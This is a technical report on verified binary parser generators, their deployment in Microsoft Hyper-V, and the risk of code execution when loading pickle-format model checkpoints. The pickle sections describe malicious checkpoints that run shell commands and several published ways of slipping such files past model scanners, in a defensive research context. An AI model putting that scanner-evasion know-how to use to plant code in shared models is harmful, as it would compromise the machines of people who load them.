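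Guests used to have no reason to distrust the host, since it could read their memory anyway. With confidential computing, processors can shield a guest's memory from the host, so customers need not trust the cloud operator with their data. That protection does little good if a malformed message from the host can take over the guest's network driver. The guest therefore has to validate what it receives as carefully as the host does, and Swamy and colleagues wrote specifications for messages in both directions.

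The messages come in layers. The outermost layer uses a protocol called NVSP, and the host accepts 13 kinds of NVSP message. One of them points to a message in a second protocol, RNDIS, which carries either an ordinary Ethernet frame or a command with its own payload. The guest side has 56 cases of such commands, and some contain structures from a third protocol, NDIS. The validators are layered in the same way, so the switch checks each layer when it reaches it and can start work before validating the entire packet.

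Copying every packet from guest to host would take time, so packets may stay in memory that both can access. This exposes the host to the double fetches described in the previous section, since a guest could change a packet's size field after the host checks it and before the host reads it again. Even a very short gap between the two reads is enough, because the guest controls its own processors and can keep retrying.

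In a single pass, the verified parser validates the packet and copies the fields the host needs. The guest can change the packet during that pass, so the host may copy the beginning of one version and the end of another. This is harmless because the guest could have sent the same mixture itself, and the parser checks it like any other packet. The host then works from its private copy. If unverified code elsewhere in the switch reread a field from shared memory, the proof would not cover that read.

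According to the Project Everest Team, Microsoft would not deploy the parsers without a proof that they were free of double fetches, and the researchers had to add that proof quickly to meet the product's deadlines.

### Size, speed and testing

The specification of the four protocols is 5,026 lines of 3D and defines 137 structs, 22 case types and 30 enums (lists of permitted values). EverParse verified it and generated about 23,000 lines of C in 82 seconds on a laptop. Later Microsoft accounts give a figure of about 30,000 lines. Running the tool was clearly easier than working out the formats, which the engineers had to do from existing code because some of the protocols were proprietary and had changed over many years.

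The Windows team feared that extra checks would slow the switch down, so it allowed the new parsers to add no more than 2% to the processor cycles spent on each byte. Internal measurements confirmed that they stayed within this limit. In some configurations they were slightly faster than the old code, because they avoided double fetches and so did not need some of the copies the old code made. Microsoft has not published the detailed measurements.

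A separate team reviewed the security of the new code and tested it by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. The fuzzers found no bugs in the parsing code. Swamy and colleagues also spent several days running Sage, a fuzzer that analyses the code to find inputs for paths it has not yet tried, and found no bugs.

Some of Microsoft's existing fuzzers stopped working effectively once the parsers were in place. The fuzzers had been producing malformed packets, and the verified parsers rejected every one, so none reached the code behind them. This is good evidence that the parsers work, but it also left the unverified code behind them less tested, at least until the fuzzing teams could adapt. The researchers began helping those teams use the 3D specifications to generate well-formed packets, which pass the parsers and test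 the rest of the switch. An AI company that put a verified parser in front of an inference server would probably have to change its fuzzers in the same way.

Omar Cardona, the network team's engineering lead, told Microsoft Research in 2021 that the team could not have handled so many complex messages by hand in the time available. A specification is several times shorter than the C it replaces, and to change a format, engineers edit the specification and run the tool again. Microsoft added EverParse to the Windows build system, so any Windows developer can do this. When engineers reorganise a specification without meaning to change the format, they can use F* to prove that the old and new versions are equivalent. By June 2025 nobody had patched the generated C directly, and the Project Everest Team reported that the code had run in production for five years "without incident".

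All these reports come from Microsoft or from people who worked on EverParse. The Windows specifications are proprietary, so outsiders can download and test the tool but cannot inspect its most important use. The security team also studied past and open bugs that the new parsers fixed or would have fixed. This would be the most useful evidence, but Microsoft has not published how many such bugs there were. The easiest claim to believe is that a team with strict performance requirements and a product to ship accepted generated, verified code in an operating system kernel and was still using it years later.

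### Where Microsoft uses it now

Microsoft's accounts give different dates for the deployment, probably because they refer to different stages. Ramananandro said in a talk that EverParse has been in Windows and Azure since 2019. In May 2021, Ramananandro wrote that the team had maintained the code in Windows for 18 months, which is consistent with a 2019 start. At that point, according to Ramananandro, the hardened network software was available through the Windows Insider Program, which offers test versions of Windows. It later shipped in Windows 11. According to the Project Everest Team, EverParse code has checked the outer headers of every message in Azure's virtual network, in both directions, since 2021.

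Ramananandro reported that by 2025 the verified parsers handled every network packet passing through Hyper-V on Windows 10, Windows 11 and Azure, and that three other areas of Windows networking had adopted EverParse. According to the Project Everest Team, Microsoft products also use 3D to parse file formats and to validate data structures that contain many pointers.

eBPF for Windows also uses EverParse. It lets administrators load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A compiler turns such a program into eBPF bytecode and stores it in an ELF file, a common format for compiled code (Microsoft, 2022). Ramananandro lists ELF for eBPF among the formats that EverParse handles, so 3D is not confined to network packets. An ELF file begins with a header that gives the positions and sizes of tables elsewhere in the file, so it poses some of the same problems as a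 binary checkpoint. A verified ELF parser can establish that the tables lie within the file. A separate component of eBPF checks whether the program is safe to run in the kernel.

The most obvious gap is in TCP/IP. By 2022, Swamy and colleagues had written specifications for Ethernet, TCP, UDP, ICMP, both versions of IP and VXLAN in 819 lines of 3D, and were working on integrating them. Three years later, Ramananandro still described "TCP, etc." as in progress. The small size of the specifications suggests that describing the formats did not cause the delay. Fitting a new parser into old, heavily used code may be harder, since the existing checks can be spread across many functions. In the guest's driver, for instance, the engineers had to gather scattered message handling into two places before they could put verified parsers there.

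### Flaws disclosed since deployment

The verified parsers cover only part of the virtual switch. Code that manages connections, schedules work and releases memory is still ordinary C, and Swamy and colleagues state that their proofs do not extend to it. Researchers have continued to find serious flaws in the switch.

CVE-2021-28476 allowed a guest to crash the host or run code on it, with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. According to Binary Defense, the flaw first appeared in a build from August 2019, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2021. Those dates overlap with the early deployment of EverParse, but the flaw affected Windows 10 and Windows Server 2012 to 2019. In May 2021, Microsoft was still offering the hardened switch through its testing programme and promising it for future versions of Windows Server. At least the affected server versions were therefore probably running the old parsers,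 so the flaw is better evidence that verified parsers are needed than that they failed.

On 14 July 2026 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-57092, another flaw in the virtual switch, with a severity score of 9.9. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-57092* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's description of it as a "use after free", an error in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. According to Action1's *CVE-2026-57092*, an attacker with few privileges in a guest could trigger it with a crafted network request and might gain control of the host. Microsoft thought exploitation less likely and knew of no attacks. The affected versions include Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025, which are recent enough to contain the verified parsers, so this flaw is harder to explain by timing than the earlier one.

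Microsoft has not identified the faulty code, but a use-after-free error suggests that the fault is outside the parsers. A generated validator allocates no heap memory, and F* proves that it accesses only memory that is still valid, as long as the surrounding code meets the validator's preconditions. That code can still introduce the error. For example, an action may give the switch a pointer to the data in a packet. If the switch frees the packet's buffer and then follows the pointer, it has a use after free even though the parser worked correctly. A well-formed request can trigger this type of error, whether or not CVE-2026-57092 worked this way.

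A flaw disclosed the next day looks more like a parsing error. Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Hyper-V netvsc Out-Of-Bounds Read Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) concerns the guest's network driver, netvsc, which failed to validate some data properly and could read past the end of a structure. EverParse is supposed to prevent such reads, but the verified parsers in netvsc check messages from the host, whereas the attacker here is a user inside the guest who wants to take over that guest's kernel. The bad data therefore probably entered by a route that the specifications did not cover. The advisory does not name the faulty function, so the error could instead be in a specification or in the code around a parser.

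Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (2026) lists a critical flaw in Windows TCP/IP, CVE-2026-54999, which may have nothing to do with parsing. Ramananandro's talk opened with an older parsing flaw in the same software, which let an attacker run code on a Windows machine over the network by sending a malformed ICMPv6 message. In 2022, ICMP was one of the protocols for which the researchers had a specification but no parser in production.

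## Which formats can other verified parser generators handle?

EverParse's 3D language suited the messages in Hyper-V, but it lacks recursion, so it cannot describe JSON. The 2022 tool also cannot generate code that writes files. Other tools cover some of what 3D leaves out, but each handles only a limited class of formats, because its proofs rely on properties that the whole class shares. A verified parser for a tokenizer file or a checkpoint therefore requires a tool that can express its format.

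### Proofs about who may use which memory

In 2025 Ramananandro and colleagues presented PulseParse, a library that keeps many of EverParse's mathematical format definitions but replaces the executable code. Their proofs about this code use separation logic, in which a statement about a region of memory also includes permission to use it. If A describes one region and B another, A ∗ B means that both statements hold and the regions don't overlap. Changing the first region therefore cannot make B false, and this needs no separate proof.

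Suppose a buffer holds a name followed by a number. PulseParse has a function that splits the buffer into two smaller ones without copying anything. Let W be the right to use the whole buffer, and N and M the rights to use the parts with the name and the number. The program gives up W and receives:

N ∗ M ∗ ((N ∗ M) −∗ W)

The last part of the formula uses X −∗ Y, which means that a program holding X can exchange it for Y. When the program has finished with the two parts of the buffer, it can exchange them for the whole buffer. The formula does not specify where the name ends or the number begins. In the original EverParse library, engineers had to reason about such positions throughout their proofs.

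EverParse and PulseParse differ most in serialization. With EverParse, a program had to write each field directly into the output buffer in the right order, and the programmer had to prove that every position was correct. PulseParse lets a program fill in an ordinary data structure in any order and then serialize it in one step.

### Nested data in constant memory

A parser that calls itself for every nested item can exhaust the stack, which is the problem that worried the Windows team. PulseParse avoids this for formats in which each item consists of a header that gives the number of items directly inside it, followed by just those items. A validator for such a format only has to count the items it still expects. The count starts at 1, and for each header the validator subtracts 1 and adds the number of items directly inside.

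CBOR, the binary format for JSON-like data, meets these conditions. In CBOR the list [1, [2, 3]] takes up five bytes:

| Byte | Meaning | Items still expected |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 |
| 82 | list of two items | 1 − 1 + 2 = 2 |
| 01 | the number 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 82 | list of two items | 1 − 1 + 2 = 2 |
| 02 | the number 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 03 | the number 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The count reaches zero at the last byte, so the list is complete. The validator stores a single number, however deep the nesting goes. Ramananandro and colleagues proved that this loop accepts the same inputs as the recursive definition of the format, and that the count never overflows. They could not prove that the stack stays small, because their logic cannot express stack use. That claim rests on the code using only loops, with no recursive functions.

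JSON falls outside this class. It marks the end of a list or object with a closing bracket instead of giving the number of items at the start, so a validator must store, for every open level, whether ] or } should close it. An optional variant of CBOR has a similar problem because it ends lists of unstated length with a stop marker. Ramananandro and colleagues left this variant out. A validator would have to store how many items remain after each marker, and an attacker could exhaust its memory with a valid message. A JSON validator could limit the depth of nesting instead, but it would then reject some valid JSON.

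### Schemas that allow only one reading

EverCBOR is a CBOR library built on PulseParse, with versions in C and safe Rust. General CBOR allows the same data to be encoded in more than one way. The number 5 can be written as 05 or 18 05, and the entries of a map (CBOR's equivalent of a JSON object) can come in any order. The deterministic subset requires the shortest form of each number and map entries sorted by the bytes of their keys.

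Sorting map entries by key also makes duplicate keys easier to detect. A CBOR key can itself be a map, so checking whether two keys are equal may require comparing two maps whose entries are in different orders, which takes more stack space the deeper the maps are nested. If the entries are sorted, the validator only has to check that each key comes after the previous one. F* lacks support for floating-point numbers, so EverCBOR does not support them and cannot yet read every valid CBOR file.

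Most programs expect particular fields rather than arbitrary CBOR. Standards bodies describe those fields in a schema language called CDDL. EverCDDL turns a CDDL schema into data types, validators, parsers and serializers without requiring the user to write proofs. However, CDDL permits ambiguous schemas. For example, if a schema allows "an unsigned integer or anything", a program can serialize 42 as the second alternative. The parser tries the alternatives in order and returns 42 as the first, so the parsed value differs from the original.

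Maps cause a subtler problem. A schema might require an entry with key 18 that holds a number, and then allow any further entries with integer keys. A program could try to store one value for key 18 in the required part and another in the general part, but a map can hold only one of them. EverCDDL rewrites this schema so that the general part excludes key 18. It then checks that alternatives never overlap, that different parts of a map use different keys, and that a repeated part of a list cannot also match what follows it. It rejects any schema that fails these checks. For schemas that pass, Ramananandro and colleagues have proved that the parser never gives two different CBOR items the same value, and that parsing a serialized value returns the original.

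EverCDDL also rejects recursive schemas, since they would let an attacker control how much stack the parser uses. This matters little for the standards that the researchers tried. Those standards nest only two or three levels deep, so a schema's author can write out each level.

The researchers tested EverCDDL on COSE, an internet standard for signed and encrypted CBOR messages. The standard defines its formats in prose and adds a CDDL schema as an aid, but the schema conflicted with the prose in two places. It allowed two header fields to appear together, which the prose forbids. It also relied on the parser being able to backtrack after matching an optional item, which CDDL does not allow. The researchers corrected both errors before generating code.

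They compared the generated C code with QCBOR and TinyCBOR, two unverified libraries:

| Test | EverCDDL | QCBOR | TinyCBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate and parse a record of eight integers | 3.33 µs | 1.91 µs | 3.78 µs |
| Serialize that record | 0.57 µs | 0.23 µs | 0.29 µs |
| Look up a key in a map of 8,000 entries | 138 µs | 282 µs | 306 µs |
| Validate 100 million integers in nested lists | 2.67 s | 2.92 s | 2.68 s |
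| Parse those lists | 4.92 s | 2.91 s | 2.68 s |
| Serialize those lists | 2.06 s | 0.75 s | 1.23 s |

The verified code is about as fast at validation and faster at lookups, where sorted keys let it stop early and compare raw bytes. It is clearly slower at parsing nested lists, because after finishing an inner list it goes through that list again to find the next one. Serialization takes roughly two to three times as long. The researchers had not yet optimised the code and expect to narrow these gaps. The difference hardly matters for a signed COSE message, since parsing took 2.4 microseconds and checking the signature with OpenSSL took almost 100.

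Using PulseParse for a format other than CBOR requires writing definitions and proofs in F* and its extension Pulse. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a system that encodes security policies as message formats. It rejects PulseParse because of this requirement and uses 3D, so that policy authors don't have to write proofs. Ramananandro and colleagues hope to rebuild EverParse and 3D on top of PulseParse, which would let 3D generate serializers as well as parsers.

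### Vest and Rust

Vest, the source of the worked example with the tag, length and payload, generates Rust instead of C. Its proofs go through Verus, a tool that checks mathematical conditions written into Rust code. The example might look like this in Vest's own format language:

```
message = {
  @tag: u8,
  @len: u16,
  payload: [u8; @len] >>= choose (@tag) {
    1 => text,
    2 => number,
  },
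}
```

The @ marks a dependent field, and the >>= symbol passes the payload's bytes to the format the tag selects. Vest turns a few lines like these into a Rust data type, a parser, a serializer and a function that calculates how much space a value needs.

Earlier libraries needed separate combinators for parsing and serializing, and a separate proof function for each property. A Vest combinator both parses and serializes, and it includes the proofs of both round-trip laws. Because the parser and serializer come from the same definition, they cannot become inconsistent when the format changes.

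This design also gives the solver simpler formulas to check. According to Vest's test materials, Verus verifies the generated code for each of three test formats within seconds, while EverParse's code takes several hours to verify. The comparison uses the 2019 version of EverParse, not the much faster 3D tool.

Cai and colleagues compared Vest's speed with that of three unverified Rust parsers used in practice: Rust Bitcoin, the TLS library Rustls, and wasmparser, which reads WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs. The tests used 1,000 Bitcoin blocks totalling about 670 megabytes, connections to the 100 most visited web domains, and 30 compiled C programs. Vest matched or beat the hand-written code. Because these formats are substantial, the result is good evidence that proofs need not slow a binary parser down. Vest also resists basic side-channel attacks, such as the timing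 attacks that EverParse's proofs do not rule out.

Vest's range is narrower than PulseParse's in one respect. In August 2025, its developers said they were still working on recursive formats, formats made of individual bits, and "pointer-rich" formats, in which a number in one part of a file gives the position of data elsewhere. The library's reference documentation lists more than 20 combinators, but none for recursion or for following such a position, so the released version probably supports neither. A development branch has begun to handle formats that lack some of the usual guarantees, such as those with several valid encodings.

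Formats that contain byte positions are awkward for all these libraries, because a combinator normally reads whatever comes next. Daedalus, an unverified tool that generates C++, is more flexible, and developers have used it at scale for PDF, whose files contain tables of byte positions. Ramananandro and colleagues point out that Daedalus is meant to provide memory safety without a formal proof and has no serializers.

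### Several encodings and several versions

PulseParse and Vest work best when each value has one encoding, but many formats weren't designed that way. Protocol Buffers, Google's binary format for structured messages, lets the fields of a message appear in any order, so a parser has to accept many byte sequences for the same value. Narcissus fits this case well because it defines formats as relations. In 2019, Ye and Delaware published a verified compiler for Protocol Buffers, built, like Narcissus, in Rocq (formerly Coq), a program for writing and checking proofs.

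A drawback of Narcissus is that it generates purely functional OCaml programs, which build new data instead of working directly on a buffer. Ramananandro and colleagues also note that Narcissus comes with no proof of non-malleability, a property that a format like Protocol Buffers lacks anyway.

*VUPER* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verified parser generator for UPER, a compact encoding of ASN.1 messages used in 4G and 5G networks and in communication between vehicles. UPER ignores byte boundaries, so an integer from 1 to 8 takes up three bits and the next field starts at the fourth bit. Most verified libraries work in whole bytes, so the researchers had to write new proofs about shifting and combining bits.

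UPER messages can also carry fields from a later version of the standard, which an older phone must skip. If the phone then serializes the fields it parsed, the skipped fields are missing and the bytes differ from the ones it received, so the byte round trip fails for a valid message. A strict library could reject every message with unknown fields, but old phones would stop working with new networks. VUPER's parser instead returns a flag that shows whether it found fields it did not recognise. If it found none, the full byte round trip holds. Otherwise, a weaker law guarantees that the serializer can still encode the parsed value, though perhaps as different bytes. This ensures that the parser does not let an invalid value through when it skips unknown fields.

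Zhou and colleagues intend VUPER mainly as a reference for testing other parsers. They tested 11 parsers against it, four of them commercial, and found 20 kinds of deviation from the standard. In a smaller test covering five open-source parsers and 14 of these deviations, comparing the parsers with one another revealed only five of the deviations. Some mistakes were common to every parser, so comparing them could not reveal those mistakes.

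Several of the deviations had practical consequences. A field for an integer from 1 to 6 needs three bits, which can also encode 7 and 8, and some parsers never checked for those values. Because of another missing check, the open-source phone software OpenAirInterface accepted a list of seven or more networks from a fake base station, although the standard allows at most six. It crashed later, when it tried to report its choice in a field that only goes up to 6.

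Strictness can also make a parser reject usable messages. VUPER rejected 3,906 of 18,499 real messages from one 5G operator, about 21%, while every other parser accepted all of them. The operator's equipment had written out default values that the standard requires senders to omit. VUPER followed the standard correctly, but a phone that used it would ignore a fifth of this network's messages because of a harmless mistake. Anyone replacing an old parser with a verified one should expect similar rejections, and should first test the new parser on a large sample of existing files.

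VUPER is also slow for network software, taking about four times as long as C libraries on 5G messages, though only a quarter as long as Python ones. The researchers did not prove that its OCaml code is memory-safe, relying instead on the OCaml system for that. They estimate that the work, which included writing 12,000 lines of Rocq, took four to five person-months.

The paper compares seven verified parser systems, five of them for some form of ASN.1. Of those five, only VUPER handles fields added in later versions, but the paper gives it no credit for efficiency. Only EverParse and an earlier UPER parser get any, and the UPER parser lacks common features and limits the size of its input. So far, few verified parsers have combined support for expressive formats with fast code.

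### Verified parsers for text

A different line of research handles JSON and other text formats by starting from grammars. A grammar is a set of rules, such as "a list is an opening bracket, then values separated by commas, then a closing bracket". The rules for lists and values can refer to each other, so a grammar can describe recursive formats. A parser generator turns the rules into a program, and a proof shows that the program accepts the texts the grammar describes.

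The main methods differ in how they choose between rules. An LL(1) parser looks only at the next symbol, which is enough for JSON because the first character of a value shows whether it is an object, a list, a string, a number, true, false or null. An ALL(\*) parser can look as far ahead as it needs to. A parsing expression grammar lists its alternatives in order of preference, and the parser takes the first one that matches. CDDL treats lists in a similar way, and the optional item in the COSE schema was wrong because the schema was written as if CDDL did not.

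Researchers have verified all three methods. Ramananandro and colleagues cite an LL(1) parser generator and an ALL(\*) parser by Lasser and colleagues, both in Rocq, and a parser for parsing expression grammars by Blaudeau and Shankar in PVS, another proof system. They class all of these as purely functional work. So the tools here that are suited to JSON do not produce fast C or Rust, and those that do cannot describe JSON of unlimited depth.

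A JSON grammar determines which texts are valid, but not how a program should treat duplicate keys or round a number with 40 decimal places, so a proof about the grammar doesn't cover those choices. Someone has to specify them separately and prove that the code follows them.

Another option is to put a verified program in front of a binary parser. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* does this for HTTP, a text protocol that EverParse cannot describe. A preprocessor written and verified in F* handles the text first, and an unmodified EverParse validator checks the result. The same arrangement might work for JSON, but the preprocessor would have to handle nesting, quotation marks and escaped characters, which is most of the work of parsing JSON. If one organisation controls both the writer and the reader of a file, it would probably be easier to replace JSON with deterministic CBOR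 and use EverCDDL.

The table below compares the tools. "Fixed depth" means that the format description limits how deeply data can nest.

| Tool | Output language | Recursion | Serializer | Main properties proved | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverParse3D | C | fixed depth | no | memory safety, correct validation, non-malleability, no double fetches | Windows and Azure |
| EverCBOR (on PulseParse) | C, Rust | any depth, if headers give the number of items | yes | memory safety, correctness, non-malleability of deterministic CBOR | basis of EverCDDL |
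| EverCDDL | C, Rust | fixed depth | yes | as EverCBOR, plus a single reading for each schema | research versions of COSE signing and a secure boot protocol |
| Vest | Rust | fixed depth | yes | memory safety, both round trips, termination, no panics | research tools for certificates (Verdict) and security protocols (OwlC) |
| Narcissus | OCaml | at least fixed depth | yes | parser and serializer both agree with the format relation | research |
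| VUPER | OCaml | at least fixed depth | yes | value round trip; byte round trip, or a weaker law if fields are unknown | testing of 4G, 5G and vehicle software |
| LL(1), ALL(\*) and parsing expression parsers | functional code from Rocq or PVS | any depth | no | agreement with the grammar | research |

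## Why does loading a pickle file run code, and can a parser prevent it?

A pickle file is a program, and loading it means running it, whereas the tools in the previous section all treat their input as data. Python's pickle module runs the program in a small interpreter called the pickle machine. The machine reads one instruction at a time and keeps the results on a stack, where instructions add and remove values at the top. When it reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the top value as the loaded object.

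Most pickle instructions push a number or text, or gather several values into a list. But GLOBAL imports a function or class by name, and REDUCE calls it. The 24-byte file below uses both to call len, a Python function that here counts the characters in a piece of text. ⏎ stands for a one-byte line break.

| Bytes | Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| c builtins ⏎ len ⏎ | GLOBAL | imports len | len |
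| V embed ⏎ | UNICODE | pushes a text | len, "embed" |
| 85 (hexadecimal) | TUPLE1 | wraps the text as a list of arguments | len, ("embed") |
| R | REDUCE | calls len with those arguments | 5 |
| . | STOP | returns the top value | empty |

The pickle machine obtained the number 5, which appears nowhere in the file, by calling len during loading. An attacker would instead name a function that runs shell commands and supply a command as the text. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows a file in which such a call comes before the instructions for the original model, so the victim may get a working model and notice nothing.

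Pickle files can contain function calls so that programs can save almost any Python object. A class can define a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. When a program saves an object of that class, pickle writes the function's name and the arguments to the file, and the loader calls the function to rebuild the object.

PyTorch, the main library for building models, relies on this for tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, torch.save writes an uncompressed ZIP archive. One file in the archive, data.pkl, contains the pickle program, and separate files contain the raw numbers. The program calls functions that turn these numbers into tensors of the right shape. Nearly all of a large checkpoint is therefore plain data, and the danger comes from the small pickle program.

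### A correct parser would still make the call

The pickle format lets a file call any function that Python can import. Even a pickle loader proved to follow the format correctly would therefore run an attacker's command in the file, because blocking the command would violate the loader's specification. The same is true of pickle data received over a network.

A specification of the full pickle format would be hard to write. The proofs described earlier start from a function p that depends only on the bytes, but the value of a pickle file also depends on what the called functions do. They might read the clock, download something or behave differently in another version of a library, so the same bytes can produce different values on two machines. The specification would have to include Python and every library installed with it.

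Pickle has no official specification, only three implementations that come with Python, as Applegate and Kellas (2026) point out in *PickleFuzzer*. Two load files, one written in Python and the other in C, while the third only lists a file's instructions without running them. Applegate and Kellas generated random valid programs, ran them through all three implementations and found 14 discrepancies. For example, both loaders accepted certain whole numbers written in base 16, but the third implementation stopped with an error.

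That discrepancy matters because model scanners rely on the lister to search pickle files for dangerous calls before anyone loads them. Applegate and Kellas built a malicious file containing a base-16 number. The scanner picklescan raised no alert in its summary, and the file ran shell commands when loaded. Three of the other discrepancies also let an attacker get past scanners.

Most scanners compare the imported names with a list of banned functions. An attacker can get past them by using an unlisted harmful function, or by reaching a banned one through a module that looks harmless. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) built one file of each kind, and both got past the scanner ModelScan. Stricter scanners raise too many false alarms. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25%). The paper's scanner,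 also called DITTO, tracks the stack and judges each call by how the file uses it. It caught all 92 malicious models in the paper's benchmark and flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. But an attacker can test a file against a public scanner before uploading it, so results on known attacks don't reliably predict results on new ones.

### PyTorch's weights_only option

Verification can help only if the pickle language is first restricted so that a file cannot choose which code runs. PyTorch took a step in this direction with torch.load's weights_only option, which replaces Python's pickle machine with a restricted one.

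In an earlier version of PyTorch's source code, the restricted machine supports 34 instructions and stops with an error at any other. GLOBAL looks up the name in a table of tensor types, a few containers and the functions that rebuild tensors, instead of importing it. REDUCE calls only functions from the table. BUILD, which changes the fields of an existing object, works only on three types. The len example would fail at its first instruction because len is not in the table. Users can add names to the table, which the file can then use.

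The option first appeared in PyTorch 1.13 in 2022, but users had to switch it on. In November 2024, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that it would become the default. The announcement mentioned an incident in which a ByteDance intern had attacked a training cluster by putting code into checkpoints. The default changed in PyTorch 2.6, which *Weekly Project News* dates to 29 January 2025. PyTorch described the change as a security improvement that breaks compatibility with older code.

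In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) recorded a critical flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. A malicious checkpoint could run commands even when users had taken the precaution of switching on weights_only. Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces the report by the discoverer, Ji'an Zhou, who noted that PyTorch's documentation described the option as safe.

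The fix appears to have been a change to torch.load. The function used to pass files in TorchScript, another PyTorch format that can carry code, to a separate loader, and no longer does so when weights_only is on. If this was the whole flaw, the restricted machine never processed the malicious file, and proving the machine correct would not have prevented the attack. The Hyper-V driver flaw of July 2026 may have been similar. An engineer who installs a verified parser has to make sure that the program can't load the data any other way.

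Zhou also found a flaw inside the restricted machine, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), which could corrupt memory and might have let an attacker run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* lists two causes. SETITEM, an instruction for storing an entry in a dictionary, also worked on other types of object, and a file could declare one number of elements for a tensor but contain data for a different number. In the earlier source code, the instruction that appends to a list checks that its target is a list, but SETITEM has no equivalent check.

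The second cause is an unchecked length, like the one in the first section, and verified parsers are good at excluding this type of error. The restricted machine is written in Python, a memory-safe language, but it passes what it reads to PyTorch's C++ code, which is not memory-safe.

PyTorch's documentation now warns that weights_only does not prevent denial of service, that memory corruption "might still be possible", and that a file can produce unexpected objects that cause trouble later. For example, a program might load two harmless tensors and use one as a list of positions in the other. If the positions are too large, the program could read or write out of bounds, even though the loader worked correctly.

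The restriction also works only if people leave it on. When a load fails, the error message says that turning off `weights_only` will probably make it succeed, but that this should be done only for a trusted file. The documentation recommends turning the option off for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object instead of just its weights.

### A separate policy for each library

Many checkpoints use names that the default table doesn't allow. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file used a name that weights_only rejects. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries disable the restriction. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this to load its own models, so its users have to rely on scanners.

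PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, works out a separate policy for each library from its source code. The analysis starts at the class that represents the library's models. If the class defines its own `__reduce__` method, the policy permits the function that the method returns. Otherwise, the policy permits the file to create objects of that class, and the analysis moves on to the class's subclasses and the types of its fields, continuing until it finds no new classes.

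The policy lists the names that a file may import and, in a much shorter list, the functions that it may call. For the flair library, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. Keeping the lists separate limits the harm when the analysis includes too much, because a file can import most of the listed classes but cannot call arbitrary functions through them.

A modified pickle machine then enforces the policy. When a file imports a name outside the list, the machine inserts a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This helps with files that contain leftover training settings, which a model can run without.

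The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious files. Scanners had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two. They counted a harmless model as loaded only if it also gave the same answer to a test input as under ordinary pickle. In the table, a harmless model counts as accepted by a scanner if the scanner raised no alarm.

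| Tool | Type | Harmless models accepted | Malicious files caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | scanner | 236 of 252 (93.7%) | 75 of 84 (89.3%) |
| ModelTracer | scanner | 252 of 252 (100%) | 44 of 84 (52.4%) |
| weights_only | restricted loader | 157 of 252 (62.3%) | 84 of 84 (100%) |
| PickleBall | restricted loader | 201 of 252 (79.8%) | 84 of 84 (100%) |

Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall failed to load, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Many of those files refer to a class by a shortened name that doesn't match the one in the library's code. The weights_only option loaded no YOLO models. Speed is not an obstacle, since PickleBall needed a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and added an average of 2.6% to unpickling time.

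The perfect score on malicious files should carry less weight than the share of harmless models loaded. Known attacks call functions such as eval and system, which no model in the test needed, so any sensible list of permitted functions would stop them. An attacker who knew the policy would try to combine permitted calls to do damage. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out.

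PickleBall also falls well short of formal verification. Its guarantee holds only if the analysis correctly identifies the type of every field. No tool can always do this in Python, because a program can add fields to an object while it runs. Five of the 16 libraries needed manual changes to their source code before the analysis worked well enough. Errors in the analysis can lead a policy to permit functions that the models do not need, and nobody has proved what the permitted functions do with hostile arguments.

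### Could a restricted pickle have a verified parser?

A formal specification becomes possible if the table of permitted names is fixed and each permitted call stands for a piece of data. For example, instead of calling the function that rebuilds a tensor, a parser could return a record of its arguments: which raw data to use, the position of the first element, the tensor's shape, and its strides. A stride is the distance in the raw data between neighbouring elements along one dimension. This record depends only on the bytes, so the function p exists again.

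The specification could then state when the record is safe to use. Suppose a non-empty tensor has dimensions d₁ to dₖ and strides s₁ to sₖ, none of them negative, and begins at position o. If the archive contains N elements of raw data, numbered from zero, the tensor's last element must lie inside them:

o + (d₁ − 1)s₁ + … + (dₖ − 1)sₖ < N

For a table of 2 rows and 3 columns, stored row by row from position 0, the strides are 3 and 1. The last element is at position 0 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, so the data must contain at least six elements. If the archive contains only 16 bytes of data at four bytes per element, N, the number of elements available, is 4 and the parser rejects the file. The parser must calculate N from the actual size of the data, not from a number the file declares. This would exclude the mismatch in CVE-2026-24747. There must also be a proof that none of the multiplications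 wrap around.

Termination would be easy to prove for a pickle machine that doesn't call outside functions. Applegate and Kellas note that pickle programs have no branching instructions, so the machine runs each instruction at most once and stops by the end of the file.

Pickle also fits existing combinator libraries badly, because they work best when a header describes what follows, as in CBOR. In pickle, the items of a list come first and a later instruction collects them. A developer would probably have to write the restricted machine directly in a language such as F\* or Verus, with a limit on the size of the stack, and prove it correct without much help from the libraries.

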